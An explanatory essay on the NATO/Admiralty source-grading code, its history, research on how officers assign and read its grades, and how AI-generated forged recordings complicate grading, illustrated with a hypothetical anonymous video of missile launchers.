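# How intelligence services grade sources when any recording may be forged

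## The two grades and the problem of forged recordings

Many Western intelligence services mark an incoming report with two characters before anyone bases a judgement on it. A letter from A to F gives the reliability of the source, and a number from 1 to 6 gives the credibility of the information itself. Practitioners call the scheme the Admiralty Code, after the British naval ministry where it began, or the NATO System, after the alliance that now publishes it as doctrine.

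NATO describes intelligence work as a cycle in which a commander states what he needs to know, collectors gather information, staff process it, and the results go back to the people who need them. *AJP-2*, NATO's general intelligence doctrine, makes evaluation, or grading, the second step of processing. Staff log and sort the reports, grade them, then compare them with what they already know and draw conclusions. The officer who assigns a grade is often not the analyst who relies on it, and the analyst in turn writes for a commander or government that has to act.

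The reports come from several kinds of source. Human sources, such as agents and prisoners, tell an intelligence officer what they have seen or heard. Intercepted signals are other people's communications, which may need to be decrypted and translated. Imagery covers pictures from satellites, aircraft and drones, in which a specialist has to identify the objects. Open sources are anything available to the public, such as newspapers, broadcasts and social media posts.

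### The two scales

NATO's current text on grading is not public. Its *Allied Joint Doctrine for Intelligence Procedures* (2016) is no longer active, and the 2021 and 2022 entries in that document's history are restricted. The newest public wording is in *JDP 2-00 (4th Edition)*, the doctrine on intelligence support that the UK Ministry of Defence issued in August 2023. Its scales match those in AJP-2 word for word.

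| Rank | Letter for the source | Number for the information |
|---|---|---|
| Highest | A: Completely reliable | 1: Confirmed by other sources |
| Second | B: Usually reliable | 2: Probably true |
| Third | C: Fairly reliable | 3: Possibly true |
| Fourth | D: Not usually reliable | 4: Doubtful |
| Lowest | E: Unreliable | 5: Improbable |
| Unranked | F: Reliability cannot be judged | 6: Truth cannot be judged |

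A ratification draft of NATO's doctrine on intelligence procedures defines a 1 as "Completely credible" instead of "Confirmed by other sources". Under the draft wording, a convincing video could earn a 1 with nothing else to support it, which the confirmation wording rules out.

B2 is an ordinary good report: the source is usually right, and the information is probably true, though nobody has confirmed it.

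A service can grade a report A5 without contradiction. Suppose a harbour pilot who has never misinformed his handler reports that a submarine sailed last night, and this morning the service receives a photograph of the boat at its berth. The pilot may keep his A, since one bad report does not erase a long record, but the report gets a 5. The UK ministry says that a previously reliable source who supplies inaccurate information may have made an honest mistake or come under hostile control.

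E1 is the reverse case, in which an unreliable source reports something that other sources confirm. A reader can use the information without trusting the source.

F6 is the easiest grade to misread because it sits at the bottom of both columns and so looks like the worst mark. The UK ministry says explicitly that F6 does not make information useless. It means the grader lacked the evidence to judge, and the analyst has to evaluate the report in the context of the question at hand. E5, by contrast, means the grader judged both the source and the information unfavourably.

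### How a grader arrives at them

For a human source, the letter depends mostly on how accurate the source's earlier reports proved and how well they agreed with other sources over time. The UK ministry also has graders consider the source's motivation, expertise and level of access. NATO illustrates access with the example of a weapons factory, where a technician's account of what the weapon can do carries more weight than that of a casual observer outside the gates. For a technical source such as a radar or a camera, the letter depends on what the system can and cannot do. The ministry calls for regular review here too, because equipment ages and develops faults, and because an adversary may learn to feed it misleading signals.

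The number depends on the report. A grader can check the report for factual errors or implausible claims, and can ask whether weather or electromagnetic conditions affected collection. The UK ministry considers comparison with other sources the best test. In the US Army's manual for human intelligence collectors, information graded 1 is logical, consistent with other information on the subject, and confirmed by independent sources. A 2 is logical and consistent but unconfirmed. A 3 is reasonably logical and agrees with some of the other information. A 4 is possible but not logical, and there is no other information on the subject. A 5 is contradicted by other information.

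Graders must judge the two characters independently. NATO's stated reason is that neither rating should influence the other. An impeccable source is sometimes wrong, and a true report does not prove that its source is completely reliable. Independence also keeps readers from counting the same evidence twice. If a grader gives a report a 2 merely because its source is a B, the second character adds nothing to the first, but a reader will take it as additional support. The rule is hard to follow, and experiments have found that the two grades tend to move together.

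The UK ministry treats both grades as initial evaluations, open to revision as more information arrives. A report that looked improbable for lack of support may gain some later, and a source with a good record may show signs of enemy influence. Over the years, a service can also learn from the accumulated grades what each of its sources and agencies is good at, which helps it decide whom to task next.

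### From the Admiralty to NATO

The scheme dates from the eve of the Second World War. John Godfrey, who became Britain's Director of Naval Intelligence in 1939, found reports circulating with no clear indication of their value. He thought this "intolerable", according to *Dealing with Fake News* on the Leiden Security and Global Affairs Blog, which draws on *Room 39* (1968), Donald McLachlan's history of the naval intelligence division. Godfrey's staff began to rate the source and the information separately, with codes from A1 to D5.

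An officer who helped to devise the system left McLachlan an explanation that modern summaries tend to lose. He graded a source for a subject, and the same person could hold several letters at once. A good informant in a hospital in the French port of Brest might be an A on how many people an air raid had killed and wounded, but a C on the mechanical damage to a ship in the dockyard. An equally good informant in the port chaplain's office, who had seen the ship's list of defects, might be the opposite. A junior engine-room sailor, captured from a U-boat and speaking in good faith, might be an A or B on his own engine and as low as an E on where the boat was meant to operate. (The E does not fit a scale that stopped at D, so either the scale soon grew or the officer was remembering a later version.)

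From the start, then, reliability meant competence and access as much as honesty. After the war, NATO adopted the method, with six levels for each grade, and so did the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

### The American written descriptor

Not every service relies on the two characters. NATO does not always require them in strategic and operational reports, provided analysts still do the evaluation in their heads. The UK ministry notes that some organisations prefer a short description of the source, its access and its reporting history.

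The United States requires something similar in finished analysis. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American agencies, sets the requirement in Intelligence Community Directive 206 (ICD 206), *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*. Analysts must attach a *source descriptor*, a brief narrative of whatever affects the quality or credibility of a source. The directive's glossary lists what a descriptor may cover, including accuracy, age, access, motivation, possible bias, technical details of collection and "possible denial and deception". (Denial means hiding the truth from an adversary's collectors, and deception means planting something false.) ODNI also strongly encourages a summary statement that describes the strengths and weaknesses of the whole set of sources and any points on which they conflict.

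A written descriptor can include details that a grade such as C3 cannot, for example that a video came from an allied service, that the ally would not hand over the original file, and that the group shown in it has staged footage before. But prose is harder to compare across thousands of reports, and two writers may describe the same weakness in words of quite different strength. Deception is also an optional item, so the descriptor covers it only if the writer thinks to mention it.

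ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives* still lists ICD 206, which now has a companion standard for public and commercial data. Federal News Network reported that ODNI signed the standard in December 2024. The standard gives detailed instructions for describing sources, including whether they are credible, and asks agencies to limit the sharing of unevaluated open-source data. It also covers how officers should cite AI-generated reports, which is a separate matter from recognising a forgery made by someone else.

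### When the report is a recording

The Brest example involves only people passing on information. The Admiralty's officers designed their scales for such people, who can lie, misremember, or talk beyond their competence, and the two grades handle those failings well. Doctrine later extended the letter grade to sensors, but still assumed that a source has a record or a known accuracy by which to judge it.

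People took a recording as a trace of the event, closer to a footprint than to a statement, because a photograph is made by light from the scene, whereas a report depends on the witness's mind. Forgers could always retouch a print or stage a scene, but doing it well took skill and time, so analysts could usually spend most of their effort working out what the picture showed.

Generative AI has made that allocation of effort unsafe. *When seeing is no longer believing* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that AI can now produce convincing fake images and alter small details in real photographs. An altered photograph may be the harder problem for an analyst, because nearly everything in it is genuine and will pass a check against maps or other pictures. Frank Bradley, who leads US special operations forces, warned in 2026 that deepfakes and generative AI could put any data in doubt, according to *Искусственный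 интеллект ставит под сомнение достоверность разведданных США*, a Russian-language article that relays reporting by Defense One.

An analyst with a recording therefore faces two questions that used to seem like one. The first is about authenticity, meaning whether the claimed device captured the recording at the claimed time and place, and the second is what the recording shows. A real video of an explosion, reposted with the name of another city, is not authentic even if it is unedited. An authentic photograph of a lorry can still mislead an analyst who mistakes the lorry for a missile launcher. The Admiralty Code has no separate grade for authenticity, and there are now proposals to add one.

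A forged recording can also distort the grades of other reports. If someone had forged the photograph of the submarine at its berth and passed it to the service, the harbour pilot's report would be correct but graded 5 because the fake contradicted it. After a few more such episodes, he would lose his A as well. The number depends largely on agreement with other information, so one forged recording that a service accepts can lower the grades of honest reports and raise those of false ones.

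How exposed a service is depends on how the recording reached it.

When a service's own satellite or drone takes a picture, the service knows the device, time and position, and controls the file from capture onwards. The sensor's known accuracy is a sound basis for the letter grade for reliability. A deceiver can still put decoys in front of the lens, exploit the way the sensor works, or break into the network that stores the images. But an AI image generator is of little use to him until he has broken in.

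When a recording comes from an agent or an allied service, the receiving service already has a reliability letter for the source, but it is easy to misapply that letter to the recording itself. An agent's letter reflects what he has said in the past. It may help show whether he is honest about where he got a phone video, but not whether the video is genuine, unless he filmed it himself or knows well who did. A truthful agent can unknowingly pass on a fake, and so can a friendly foreign service. NATO recognises that the need to avoid compromising a collection method can also limit what a service shares, so the receiving analyst may get a copy and a summary instead of the original file. ICD 206 does require the citation to identify the originator, which for such material can be the partner service's country.

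**The internet.** The service may start with a file, a caption and an account name. The U.S. Army's *ATP 2-22.9* (2012), a manual on open-source intelligence, warns that such work relies mainly on second-hand sources and that deception is a particular concern. It tells analysts to ask who produced the information, how much they know about the subject, why they published it and whether they had direct access to the event. These are the Admiralty's questions too, and analysts may be unable to answer any of them about an anonymous account. Hany Farid, a specialist in digital forensics, estimates in CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect* (2026) that half of the content widely viewed online is fake. His estimate covers popular material of every kind, and the rate for battlefield video could be higher or lower.

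Online material can also disappear, so ODNI requires agencies to keep a record of any internet post they cite, normally for at least a year. Another problem is duplication. NATO warns of circular reporting, in which several agencies retransmit one source's report until it looks like several reports. The same thing happens on social media within minutes, without anyone intending it, so forty accounts showing the same clip may amount to a single unidentified source.

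## How people assign and read the grades

The Admiralty Code works only if the grader judges the source and the information separately and the reader interprets the two-character grade roughly as the grader meant it. Researchers have tested both steps since the 1960s, first with American army officers and more recently with Canadian and British analysts. Their studies did not deal with forgery, so the results describe people's habits before anyone suspects a recording is forged.

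### Assigning the grades

The best evidence of how officers grade reports outside the classroom comes from a 1968 study by Baker, McKendry and Mace of American intelligence staffs in army field exercises. Fewer than half of the reports carried both grades, according to Samet (1975), in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*. Icard (2024), in *A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence*, breaks down 695 pairs of grades from the exercises. In 87% of the pairs, the letter and the number had the same rank, as in A1, B2 or F6. B2 alone made up 75%. The officers never used 21 of the 36 possible codes, including A5 and E1.

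Careful graders would produce part of that pattern, because reliable sources report true things more often than unreliable ones. Samet adds that when a grader knows only who sent the report, the source's record is the best available estimate of whether the report is true. But this cannot explain why three quarters of the grades were B2. A reader who assumed every grade was B2 would have been right three times in four, so he would have learned very little from seeing the actual grades.

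Daniel Irwin and David Mandel, who published a critique of the scales in 2019, suggest a motive for choosing B2. *From Unreliable Sources*, an essay on how services evaluate human sources, quotes their description of the grade as an "accountability sweet spot". It presents the source as trustworthy and the information as useful without making the grader sound overconfident or uncritical. If they are right, the grade partly reflects what the grader can comfortably defend later.

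The officers ranked the information below the source in 11% of cases and above it in 2%. According to Icard's list, no officer put the information more than two ranks below the source, so A3 occurred but A4 and A5 did not.

Officers also find the number much harder to assign than the letter. In a follow-on study that Samet describes, Baker and Mace compared grades given by officers on an intelligence course with the school's own answers. The officers differed from the school on the letter about 15% of the time and on the number about 49% of the time. A flow diagram that took them through simple questions did not improve their grades. The school's answers were only another opinion, but such frequent disagreement makes the number a poor way to pass a judgement to someone who does not know the officer.

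*The effect of source reliability and information credibility on judgments of information* (Kelly, Budescu and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1978 study by Miron, Patten and Halpin, which suggests that graders use the source's reliability as a cue for the credibility of the information, but not the other way round. A report from a trusted source may therefore get a good credibility number before anyone has compared it with other information.

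### Turning a grade into a probability

Samet, at the US Army's research institute for the behavioural sciences, studied what officers understood by the grades. He tested 37 army captains near the end of a career course for intelligence officers, 21 of whom had used the scales before. They completed the main tasks twice, two weeks apart. He excluded another 12 officers because some of their answers were incoherent, so his figures probably understate the confusion in an ordinary staff.

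In one task, the captains judged which of two camps the enemy was more likely to attack. For example, a report graded A3 named the first camp and a report graded C1 named the second. They made 100 choices, and in each one the report with the better letter had the worse number. The captains followed the better number 72% of the time in the first session and 78% in the second.

In another task, a computer fault had erased one of the two characters, and the captains estimated what it had been. Ten of them gave every possibility the same chance, treating the surviving character as no help. The other 27 expected the missing character to match the surviving one. Given a C, for example, they thought a 3 most likely and gave other numbers a steadily lower chance the further they were from 3.

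Samet concluded that neither logic nor evidence supports the assumption that the two grades are independent. Two-thirds of the captains told him they could not truly judge them separately. However, doctrine requires independent judgement, which is different from statistical independence. Two thermometers in the same room will agree although neither affects the other. A grader can likewise judge a source on its record and a report on its agreement with other information, and usually arrive at matching grades. The grader breaks the rule only by copying one grade from the other, and a reader cannot tell from the grades alone whether that happened.

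The captains also estimated how likely a reported event was to be true under each of the 25 codes without an F or a 6. Their estimates averaged 0.96 for A1, 0.81 for B2 and 0.14 for E5. For the mismatched codes, they averaged 0.38 for A5 and about 0.75 for E1, so the captains thought an E1 report was about twice as likely to be true as an A5 report. On average, a drop of one rank in credibility lowered the estimate by about 0.15, and a drop of one rank in reliability lowered it by about 0.07.

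Individual answers varied widely around these averages. Some captains took "fairly reliable" to mean a 40% chance that a report was true, while others took it to mean 80%, and answers for "possibly true" covered the same range. The captains agreed most closely on A1 and least on E1. Icard cites another study in which officers gave "improbable", the label for a 5, an average probability of 17%, with individual answers from 0 to 70%. A reader may therefore think a report is more likely true than not when the grader wrote 5 to warn that it was almost certainly false.

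The captains did agree about order. When Samet ranked each captain's 25 probabilities, the average correlation between two captains' rankings was 0.89. The scales therefore convey fairly well which of two reports deserves more belief, but not how much belief either deserves.

The same person can read the grades differently depending on the question. Samet found the captains fairly consistent when they repeated the same task. Kelly and colleagues describe his comparison of two different tasks, in which a captain might choose the A3 report over the C1 report, then give A3 the lower probability. About a third of the cases were either contradictory in this way or ambiguous because the captain had given both codes the same probability. Most captains contradicted themselves at least some of the time.

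### Analysts and non-experts in 2025

Kelly and colleagues ran the largest recent test, in two experiments. The first involved 74 working analysts (52 Canadian and 22 British), 62% of whom already knew the scales. The second repeated the procedure with 175 members of the public from Canada and the United States. Each participant saw six codes with no report attached. Everyone saw A1, A5, E1 and E5. Half also saw A3 and C1, and the other half saw C5 and E3. Participants used sliders from 0 to 100 to rate how accurate, informative and trustworthy information with each code would be, and how likely they would be to use it. They answered the questions about accuracy, informativeness and use twice so the researchers could check whether their answers were consistent.

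Better letters and better numbers both raised every rating, and the two counted about equally for most questions. The analysts did rate E1 information as slightly more accurate than A5 information, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, but that result is fragile. It did not appear in the other two mismatched pairs or among the non-experts, and the researchers made a dozen such comparisons for the analysts alone.

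The ratings for trustworthiness were clearer. In all three pairs (A5 and E1, A3 and C1, C5 and E3), the analysts rated the information with the better letter as more trustworthy. The non-experts did the same in two of the three. The researchers had asked about the trustworthiness of the information, not the source, but participants gave the source more weight anyway. A commander who asks whether he can trust a video may therefore get an answer about who supplied it. Asking whether the video is accurate may get him an answer that takes more account of the evidence against it.

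Analysts were no less willing to use A5 information than E1 information. The best predictor of whether they would use a piece of information was how accurate they thought it was. Kelly and colleagues suggest that doctrine should spell out this link.

Samet's captains gave the number much more weight than these analysts did. This may be because he gave them a situation, with a camp and an attack, and asked how likely the event was, while Kelly and colleagues showed bare codes and asked about the quality of information in general. Analysts at work always have a report in front of them, which favors Samet's method, but his subjects were students on one American course fifty years ago.

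### Whether mismatched grades confuse readers

In *Meta-informational cue inconsistency and judgment of information accuracy*, Mandel, Irwin and colleagues (2023) found that analysts who judged the same code twice gave more consistent answers for matched codes, such as A1 and E5, than for mismatched ones, such as A5 and E1. Mismatched codes may be harder to interpret because the reader has to reconcile two conflicting signals.

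Kelly and colleagues, who included three members of that team, could not replicate this with larger samples and traced the original result to the scoring rule. The rule scored the gap between a person's two answers, and it tended to give a smaller error when both were near an end of the scale. People rate A1 near the top and E5 near the bottom, so the rule favoured matched codes whether or not readers rated them more consistently.

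The new rule calculates the error in two ways and keeps the larger result, which mildly penalises answers near the ends of the scale. Under this rule, the analysts were most consistent on partly matched codes such as A3 and C1, and least consistent on fully matched ones. Non-experts were also most consistent on partly matched codes, though only the difference from mismatched codes was statistically significant. When the researchers rescored the 2023 data, the advantage of matched codes disappeared there too. The average error was 0.20 for partly matched codes, 0.23 for mismatched codes and 0.30 for matched ones, where zero means two identical answers.

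The new rule isn't neutral either, because it is biased against the extremes. A fairer test compares A5 and E1 with C3, a matched code that also draws middling ratings. In the 2023 data, readers were steadier on C3 than on E1, but the difference between C3 and A5 could have been due to chance. Kelly and colleagues call the evidence inconclusive. An abstract by Kelly et al., apparently of an earlier version of the same study, reports the opposite, that matched codes produced steadier answers. The conclusion depends so much on how the researchers calculate error that it gives graders little reason to avoid A5.

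### A logic in which credibility leads

The code doesn't specify how the letter and the number combine, so readers have to work it out themselves. *From Unreliable Sources* mainly criticizes this gap, and proposes treating the number as a prior probability and the letter as the strength of the new evidence. Icard proposes a simpler rule. He concludes from Samet's work that officers treat credibility as the main judgement and reliability as an adjustment to it, and he builds a formal logic that gives credibility the same priority.

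The officer starts with the number and moves it according to the letter. An A improves it by three ranks, a B by two and a C by one, while a D worsens it by one and an E by two. An F leaves it unchanged. The result always stays between 1 and 5.

In Icard's example, a source from a hostile country reports that the country is building eight nuclear submarines. The officer looks for evidence that the country has taken delivery of eight submarine hulls and that it has decided to buy reactors. If the officer can confirm only the hull delivery, the message gets a 2, "probably true". But the source is a D, which lowers the rating one rank to 3, "possibly true".

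Setting the results for several codes beside the probabilities that Samet's captains gave shows how far the two readings differ.

| Code | Average probability from Samet's captains | Number after Icard's adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.96 | 1 |
| B2 | 0.81 | 1 |
| E1 | about 0.75 | 3 |
| C3 | 0.60 | 2 |
| B4 | 0.48 | 2 |
| D3 | 0.48 | 4 |
| A5 | 0.38 | 2 |
| E5 | 0.14 | 5 |

The captains thought E1 twice as likely as A5, but Icard's rule ranks A5 higher, as "probably true", because it adjusts more for the source. For the captains, replacing an A source with an E source lowered a report's likelihood about as much as a drop of two ranks in credibility. In Icard's logic, it can equal a drop of four. He concedes that the amounts may seem somewhat arbitrary, and the experiments he cites support the direction of the adjustments better than their size.

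An adjustment that strong is dangerous for forged recordings. If a completely reliable source passes on a clip that contradicts everything else, the rule turns a 5 into a 2. If nobody can judge the clip, its A6 grade becomes a 1, and the officer would treat the clip as confirmed although no one has confirmed it.

Icard also proposes a classification that is more useful here. It draws on experiments in which readers sorted the grades into three groups, with A to C and 1 to 3 as favourable, D and E and 4 and 5 as unfavourable, and F and 6 in between. A reader may therefore mistake F6 for a middling estimate. The classification uses three groups each for the honesty of the source and the truth of the content, and names each of the nine combinations. False content from an honest source is "misinformation", which fits an agent who unknowingly hands over a fake. A dishonest source who passes on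 something true tells a "subjective lie". The names let an officer record what he thinks went wrong, which he cannot do with a single adjusted number.

### Whether to replace the scales

Irwin and Mandel argue that "usually reliable" has no fixed meaning, so two graders can choose it for sources with quite different track records. They also object that a single letter treats reliability as fixed, when it can vary greatly with the subject, the source and the circumstances of collection. The Admiralty's officers allowed for this by giving their informants in Brest different letters for different subjects. Irwin and Mandel add that NATO's standard does not distinguish a source who saw an event from one who heard about it, or require graders to consider whether the source is competent to make the judgement he reports.

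As a remedy, they propose a list of questions for graders to ask themselves routinely. *From Unreliable Sources* gives examples about a source's motives and biases, what the source expected to see, and what it thinks the service wants to hear. Experience with Baker and Mace's flow diagram suggests that questions alone may not produce better grades, although the diagram only steered officers towards the existing codes. A written answer about the source's access would still help a reader even if the code did not change. In later work from 2024, Mandel and Irwin suggest having many people make the same judgement and combining their answers. This should cancel out individual quirks but not an error that everyone shares, and a convincing fake may fool the whole group.

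Samet proposed a more drastic change: a single number for the probability that a report is true, based on everything the grader knows, including the source's record. The service would still keep a reliability rating for each source, perhaps a separate one for each subject, to help it decide whom to task. He cited a 1970 NATO letter in which military analysts argued that numbers would also work well with computers and across languages. Of his 37 captains, 21 favoured a single scale and 16 opposed it.

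The case for keeping two characters is stronger than that vote suggests. Numbers remove the ambiguity of the words, but the grader still has to choose the right number, and Samet himself expected formidable problems in getting graders to do that accurately. A single number also doesn't show why a report is in doubt, which the analyst needs to know to decide how to check it. Samet's captains gave B4 and D3 the same probability, 0.48, but the two grades call for different checks. A B4 means a good source has reported something doubtful, so the analyst should ask where the source got it. A D3 means a poor source has reported something plausible, so the analyst should look for someone better placed to confirm it.

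Grading the source separately from the information matters most when a forged recording arrives through a trusted channel. Suppose an allied service with an excellent record passes on a video of a missile launcher on a road, and a satellite picture from the same hour shows the road empty. If the ally passed the video on in good faith, A5 is the right grade. The officers in the 1968 exercises could have used any of the 36 codes but never gave A5. A grader with the same habits would put the video near B2, so the ally's good record would help the forger in both the letter and the number.

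## Which grades a recording should get

A recording usually passes through several people before an analyst sees it, but the Admiralty Code allows only one letter for the source's reliability. When an ally sends a video and the grader writes A5, the A is the ally's grade, though the grader could have chosen to grade someone else who handled the video.

A simple case shows how much depends on that choice. At six in the morning, an account that nobody has noticed before posts a forty-second phone video on a messaging app. It shows four lorries carrying missile launchers along a country road at dusk. According to the caption, the launchers were moving yesterday evening towards a border 30 kilometres away. The account has no other posts, and its owner is anonymous. A commander on the far side of the border wants to know whether the launchers are coming.

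### Who counts as the source

The grader could give the letter to the camera, the person filming, the account that posted the video, or a service that later forwards it, and the letter would mean something different for each. A good letter means that the camera accurately records what is in front of it. For the person filming, it means that he is honest, was there and can recognise a launcher. For the account or the service, it means that its earlier posts or reports proved right.

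If someone made the clip with an AI video generator, the camera and the person filming never existed. A grader who gives either one a reliability letter assumes that the recording is authentic, which is the point most in doubt.

Doctrine does not settle what the reliability letter should grade. NATO's AJP-2 distinguishes agencies, sources and sensors, but NATO's draft procedures put the letter under the heading "Reliability of the collection capability", which could cover any of them. American analysts have to cite the most original source, according to Pangea Research's *Show Your Work*, a guide to ICD 206. According to the software company Babel Street, the newer American standard for open-source material defines a source as either an originator or a discrete parcel of data, so the recording file itself can count as a source.

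*Deepest Fakes* (Diamantis, Sullivan and Alshanetsky, 2026), an article in the George Washington Law Review, cites a different answer from the philosopher Keith Raymond Harris. Harris holds that the source of a video is whoever presents it, so when a news station shows an informant's footage, viewers should treat the station as the source.

Under the American citation rule, the source is the person filming, about whom nobody knows anything. Under Harris's definition, it is the account or the forwarding service, which may know nothing about the launchers. A grader can use both by giving the letter to whichever link is closest to the event among those whose records he can check, and noting which link he graded and who remains unknown behind it.

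### Grading the anonymous video

Nobody in this chain has a track record, so the letter is F. In the US Army's manual for human intelligence collectors, an E source has a history of invalid information. A cautious grader might choose E because the material is anonymous, but that would wrongly suggest to the commander that the service had received invalid information from this source before.

The number is harder to get right, because the video looks convincing. It is 6 until someone compares the video with other reports. The launchers are of a type that the neighbouring army owns, the light suits the hour, and dust rises behind the wheels, so a grader may be tempted to write a 3, "possibly true". But forgers can now add such details easily, and a 3 should reflect some agreement with other information, which nobody has looked for yet.

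By nine o'clock, the number may have changed. F3 is fair if an intercepted message mentions a missile unit leaving its garrison the day before, and F5 is fair if a picture from the service's own satellite shows the road empty at the hour in question. The letter remains F in both cases because nobody has found out who runs the account. A hundred reposts would not change the letter or the number.

F6 is the correct grade at six o'clock, but it gives the commander very little to go on. An anonymous phone call or a market rumour would get the same grade. He cannot tell whether specialists have yet to examine the video, in which case he can wait an hour for an answer, or have already tried and given up, in which case he needs a drone over the road.

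The commander may not get a grade at all, because NATO allows staff to send out urgent material unprocessed, with appropriate caveats. The commander then depends on how well staff word the caveat. In a useful one, they would explain that an unidentified account posted the video, that nobody has confirmed the place or date, and that a satellite will pass over the road at 8.40. ODNI's *ICD 203*, the American directive on analytic standards, has analysts explain how likely an event is and, separately, how confident they are in the basis for that judgement, and an F6 grade provides neither.

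### The same video from an ally

Now the video arrives from an allied service with a good record, and the cover note attributes it to "a local contact". The grader looks up the ally and finds that it is rated B. Whether he can give the video a B depends on how the ally got it.

If one of the ally's own officers filmed the column, the ally's track record covers both the filming and the handling of the video, and a B is fair. If an agent filmed it, the agent's letter matters more, and the ally may not want to share it. If someone at the ally's headquarters found the clip on the same messaging app, the service has received the anonymous video a second time, and the letter should stay at F. A B would be especially harmful in this case because the commander would have an F6 from the internet and perhaps a B2 from an ally, and would mistake one clip for two sources.

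If the ally has other evidence, such as an intercept that fits the video, that evidence can improve the video's credibility number, and it should arrive as a separate report with its own grade. The ally's reputation should not improve the number. If the ally will not explain where it got the video, the best code is B6, with a note that the B applies only to the ally.

Harris's advice to trust a good presenter helps the last person in the chain but, as Diamantis and colleagues point out, not the presenter. A television station can rely on what its own reporters film, but it has to check everything else, and the allied service is in the same position. If every service in a chain trusted the one before it, nobody would check the video.

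### A picture from the service's own satellite

Suppose instead that the service's own satellite photographed the road at dusk and that the picture shows four long vehicles. The satellite's known accuracy supports an A. If the picture also fits the intercept but no independent source has confirmed the column, the grade is A2.

The A applies only to how accurately the satellite recorded the scene. A human interpreter decided that the long vehicles were launchers, and the satellite's track record doesn't show how skilled he is. The vehicles may also be decoys. NATO wants commanders to understand how susceptible each collection capability is to deception, but this advice is in its guidance on collection, and the grading system has no code for it.

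A file falsely labelled as coming from the satellite is a greater danger. A contact might send in a picture of the road with the satellite's usual border, a reference number and a plausible time stamp. If the grader looks up the satellite and writes A without checking that the satellite took the picture, anyone who can copy the border and the number can get an A for a forged picture.

A sensor's letter grade describes how far to trust an image if that sensor really made it. Suppose, using invented figures, that real pictures from an A-graded satellite are right 95% of the time, that pictures falsely labelled as coming from it are right 20% of the time, and that there is an even chance that the label is true. The chance that the picture is right is then half of 95% plus half of 20%, or 57.5%. A commander who saw only the A would assume something close to 95%.

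The grader can avoid the problem by fetching the original from the satellite's archive. Harris gives television viewers similar advice. A clip on TikTok may show a fake CNN presenter introducing fake footage, but a viewer who tunes in to CNN itself will not see it. For files from outside the service's own systems, some newer tools record the source and editing history, as the Department of Defense's *CSI Content Credentials* explains. If neither method works, the picture gets an F, however good the satellite is.

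### Where the scales deal with authenticity

The US Army's manual for human intelligence collectors mentions authenticity only in its definitions of the letter grades. An A means there is no doubt about the source's "authenticity, trustworthiness, or competency", and the lower letters reflect growing doubt about the same qualities. Its definitions of the number grades deal with logic, consistency and confirmation. In a manual about people, an authentic source is someone who really is the deserter or clerk he claims to be, and such a source can still hand over a forged file.

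A forged recording can even get a good number. Perhaps the launchers really are moving, and an activist who has heard about them but has no footage generates a video to draw attention to them. Other sources then confirm the movement.

| | Launchers are moving | Launchers are not moving |
|---|---|---|
| **Authentic video** | A bystander filmed the column; number 1 | A bystander filmed lorries carrying bridge sections; number 5 |
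| **Inauthentic video** | An activist generated a video of a real movement; number 1 | A hostile service invented the column; number 5 |

The number depends on whether the launchers are moving, so it is the same for real and fake videos. An officer who sees a 1 on the activist's video might use the video to count the launchers or identify the unit, or give it to the press as proof. If a journalist then exposes the fake, the public may stop believing that the launchers are moving, even though they are.

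NATO warns analysts that they are a primary target for hostile deception, but the warning concerns interpretation, which comes three steps after evaluation has given the report its grade. Neither the draft nor the UK's 2023 doctrine has a separate authenticity rating. NATO restricts access to the current edition of its general doctrine, *Allied Joint Doctrine for Intelligence, Counter-Intelligence and Security* (2020), so outsiders cannot check whether it has added one.

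### What ICS 206-01 requires

In March 2024, ODNI and the CIA published a strategy for open-source intelligence. According to The Washington Times (2024), the agencies wanted new tradecraft and training to deal with the dangers of generative AI, including false information. Intelligence Community Standard 206-01 (ICS 206-01), the companion standard to ICD 206, followed in December. Federal News Network reported that it replaced a 2017 version that was not public.

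Pangea Research quotes the standard in a guide for practitioners. The phone video would count as publicly available information, or as commercially available information if the service bought it from a data vendor. Analysts should cite the most stable location they can find. If the provider is not the original source, the citation should include who created or owns the data, where it is hosted and any changes or additions. For the phone video, the citation could name the app, the account and the vendor, and note that the vendor had added a location tag.

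A full open-source assessment needs citations that describe each source's quality, while a daily media summary only has to identify where each item came from. A new clip will often appear in the daily summary first, so its earliest readers may learn the least about its quality.

The rules on AI mainly cover tools that analysts use themselves. If software picked out the launchers in the video, the citation should name the tool and its version and describe its accuracy and training data, according to Zubic's *ICS 206–01*, a compliance checklist. An analyst could therefore document how the software recognised the launchers without addressing whether the launchers existed. The requirement to cite AI-generated reports works only when the analyst knows that a machine produced the material.

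Neither guide lists a duty to judge whether a recording is authentic, and the standard does not require analysts to consider the question. They can raise doubts in the source descriptor, which must address credibility, and they should be suspicious if they cannot find the original source. More guidance may follow. In GovCIO Media & Research's *IC Adopts New Standards for Open-Source Intelligence*, Jason Barrett, the senior American official for open-source intelligence, called the standard "the first of several updates".

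### The case for leaving the scales alone

The Admiralty's officers used informants and prisoners even though they could not tell a good lie from the truth by listening alone. On this view, a video from a stranger is only a stranger's claim, and it was always a mistake to treat it as more. F6 suits the video as well as it suits an anonymous letter.

Diamantis and colleagues make a similar argument about courts. They assume the worst case, "deepest fakes", which cost nothing to make and which nobody can distinguish from genuine recordings by examining the content. They argue that even these present no new kind of problem, because early twentieth-century courts already had to deal with lying witnesses, paintings and doctored photographs. Adversarial trials protected courts then and still do, as each side challenges the other's evidence and jurors learn about its context.

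This is persuasive as a guide to attitude, but the comparison with courts also supports the other side. A judge considers authenticity separately, before jurors decide how much weight the evidence deserves. The American federal rules require whoever offers an item to produce enough evidence to support a finding that it is what they claim. The Admiralty Code has no such step. An intelligence service has no opposing lawyer to challenge the video unless it appoints someone to do so.

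Courts can also refuse evidence. One legal scholar whom Diamantis and colleagues cite suggests that it may be unwise to admit a video when nobody can determine its origin. But the commander cannot safely assume the launchers are absent just because the video is anonymous. Courts have little experience with deepfakes. As of September 2024, Diamantis and colleagues knew of no reported American case in which a court had found that a deepfake had entered the evidence, and they suspect this is because judges rarely think to look. Their optimism therefore rests on how courts coped with older kinds of fakery.

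### The case for a separate mark

In *Redesigning Intelligence Grading for 21st Century Threats*, Burckhardt-Bedeau (2025) argues that the present code is too coarse for deepfakes and online disinformation. His replacement divides both grades into finer sub-scales and explicitly defines authenticity, trustworthiness and corroboration. He has also built a prototype AI agent to automate some of the grading. He says the system would make grading faster, more accurate and less subjective, but the published abstract contains no test results.

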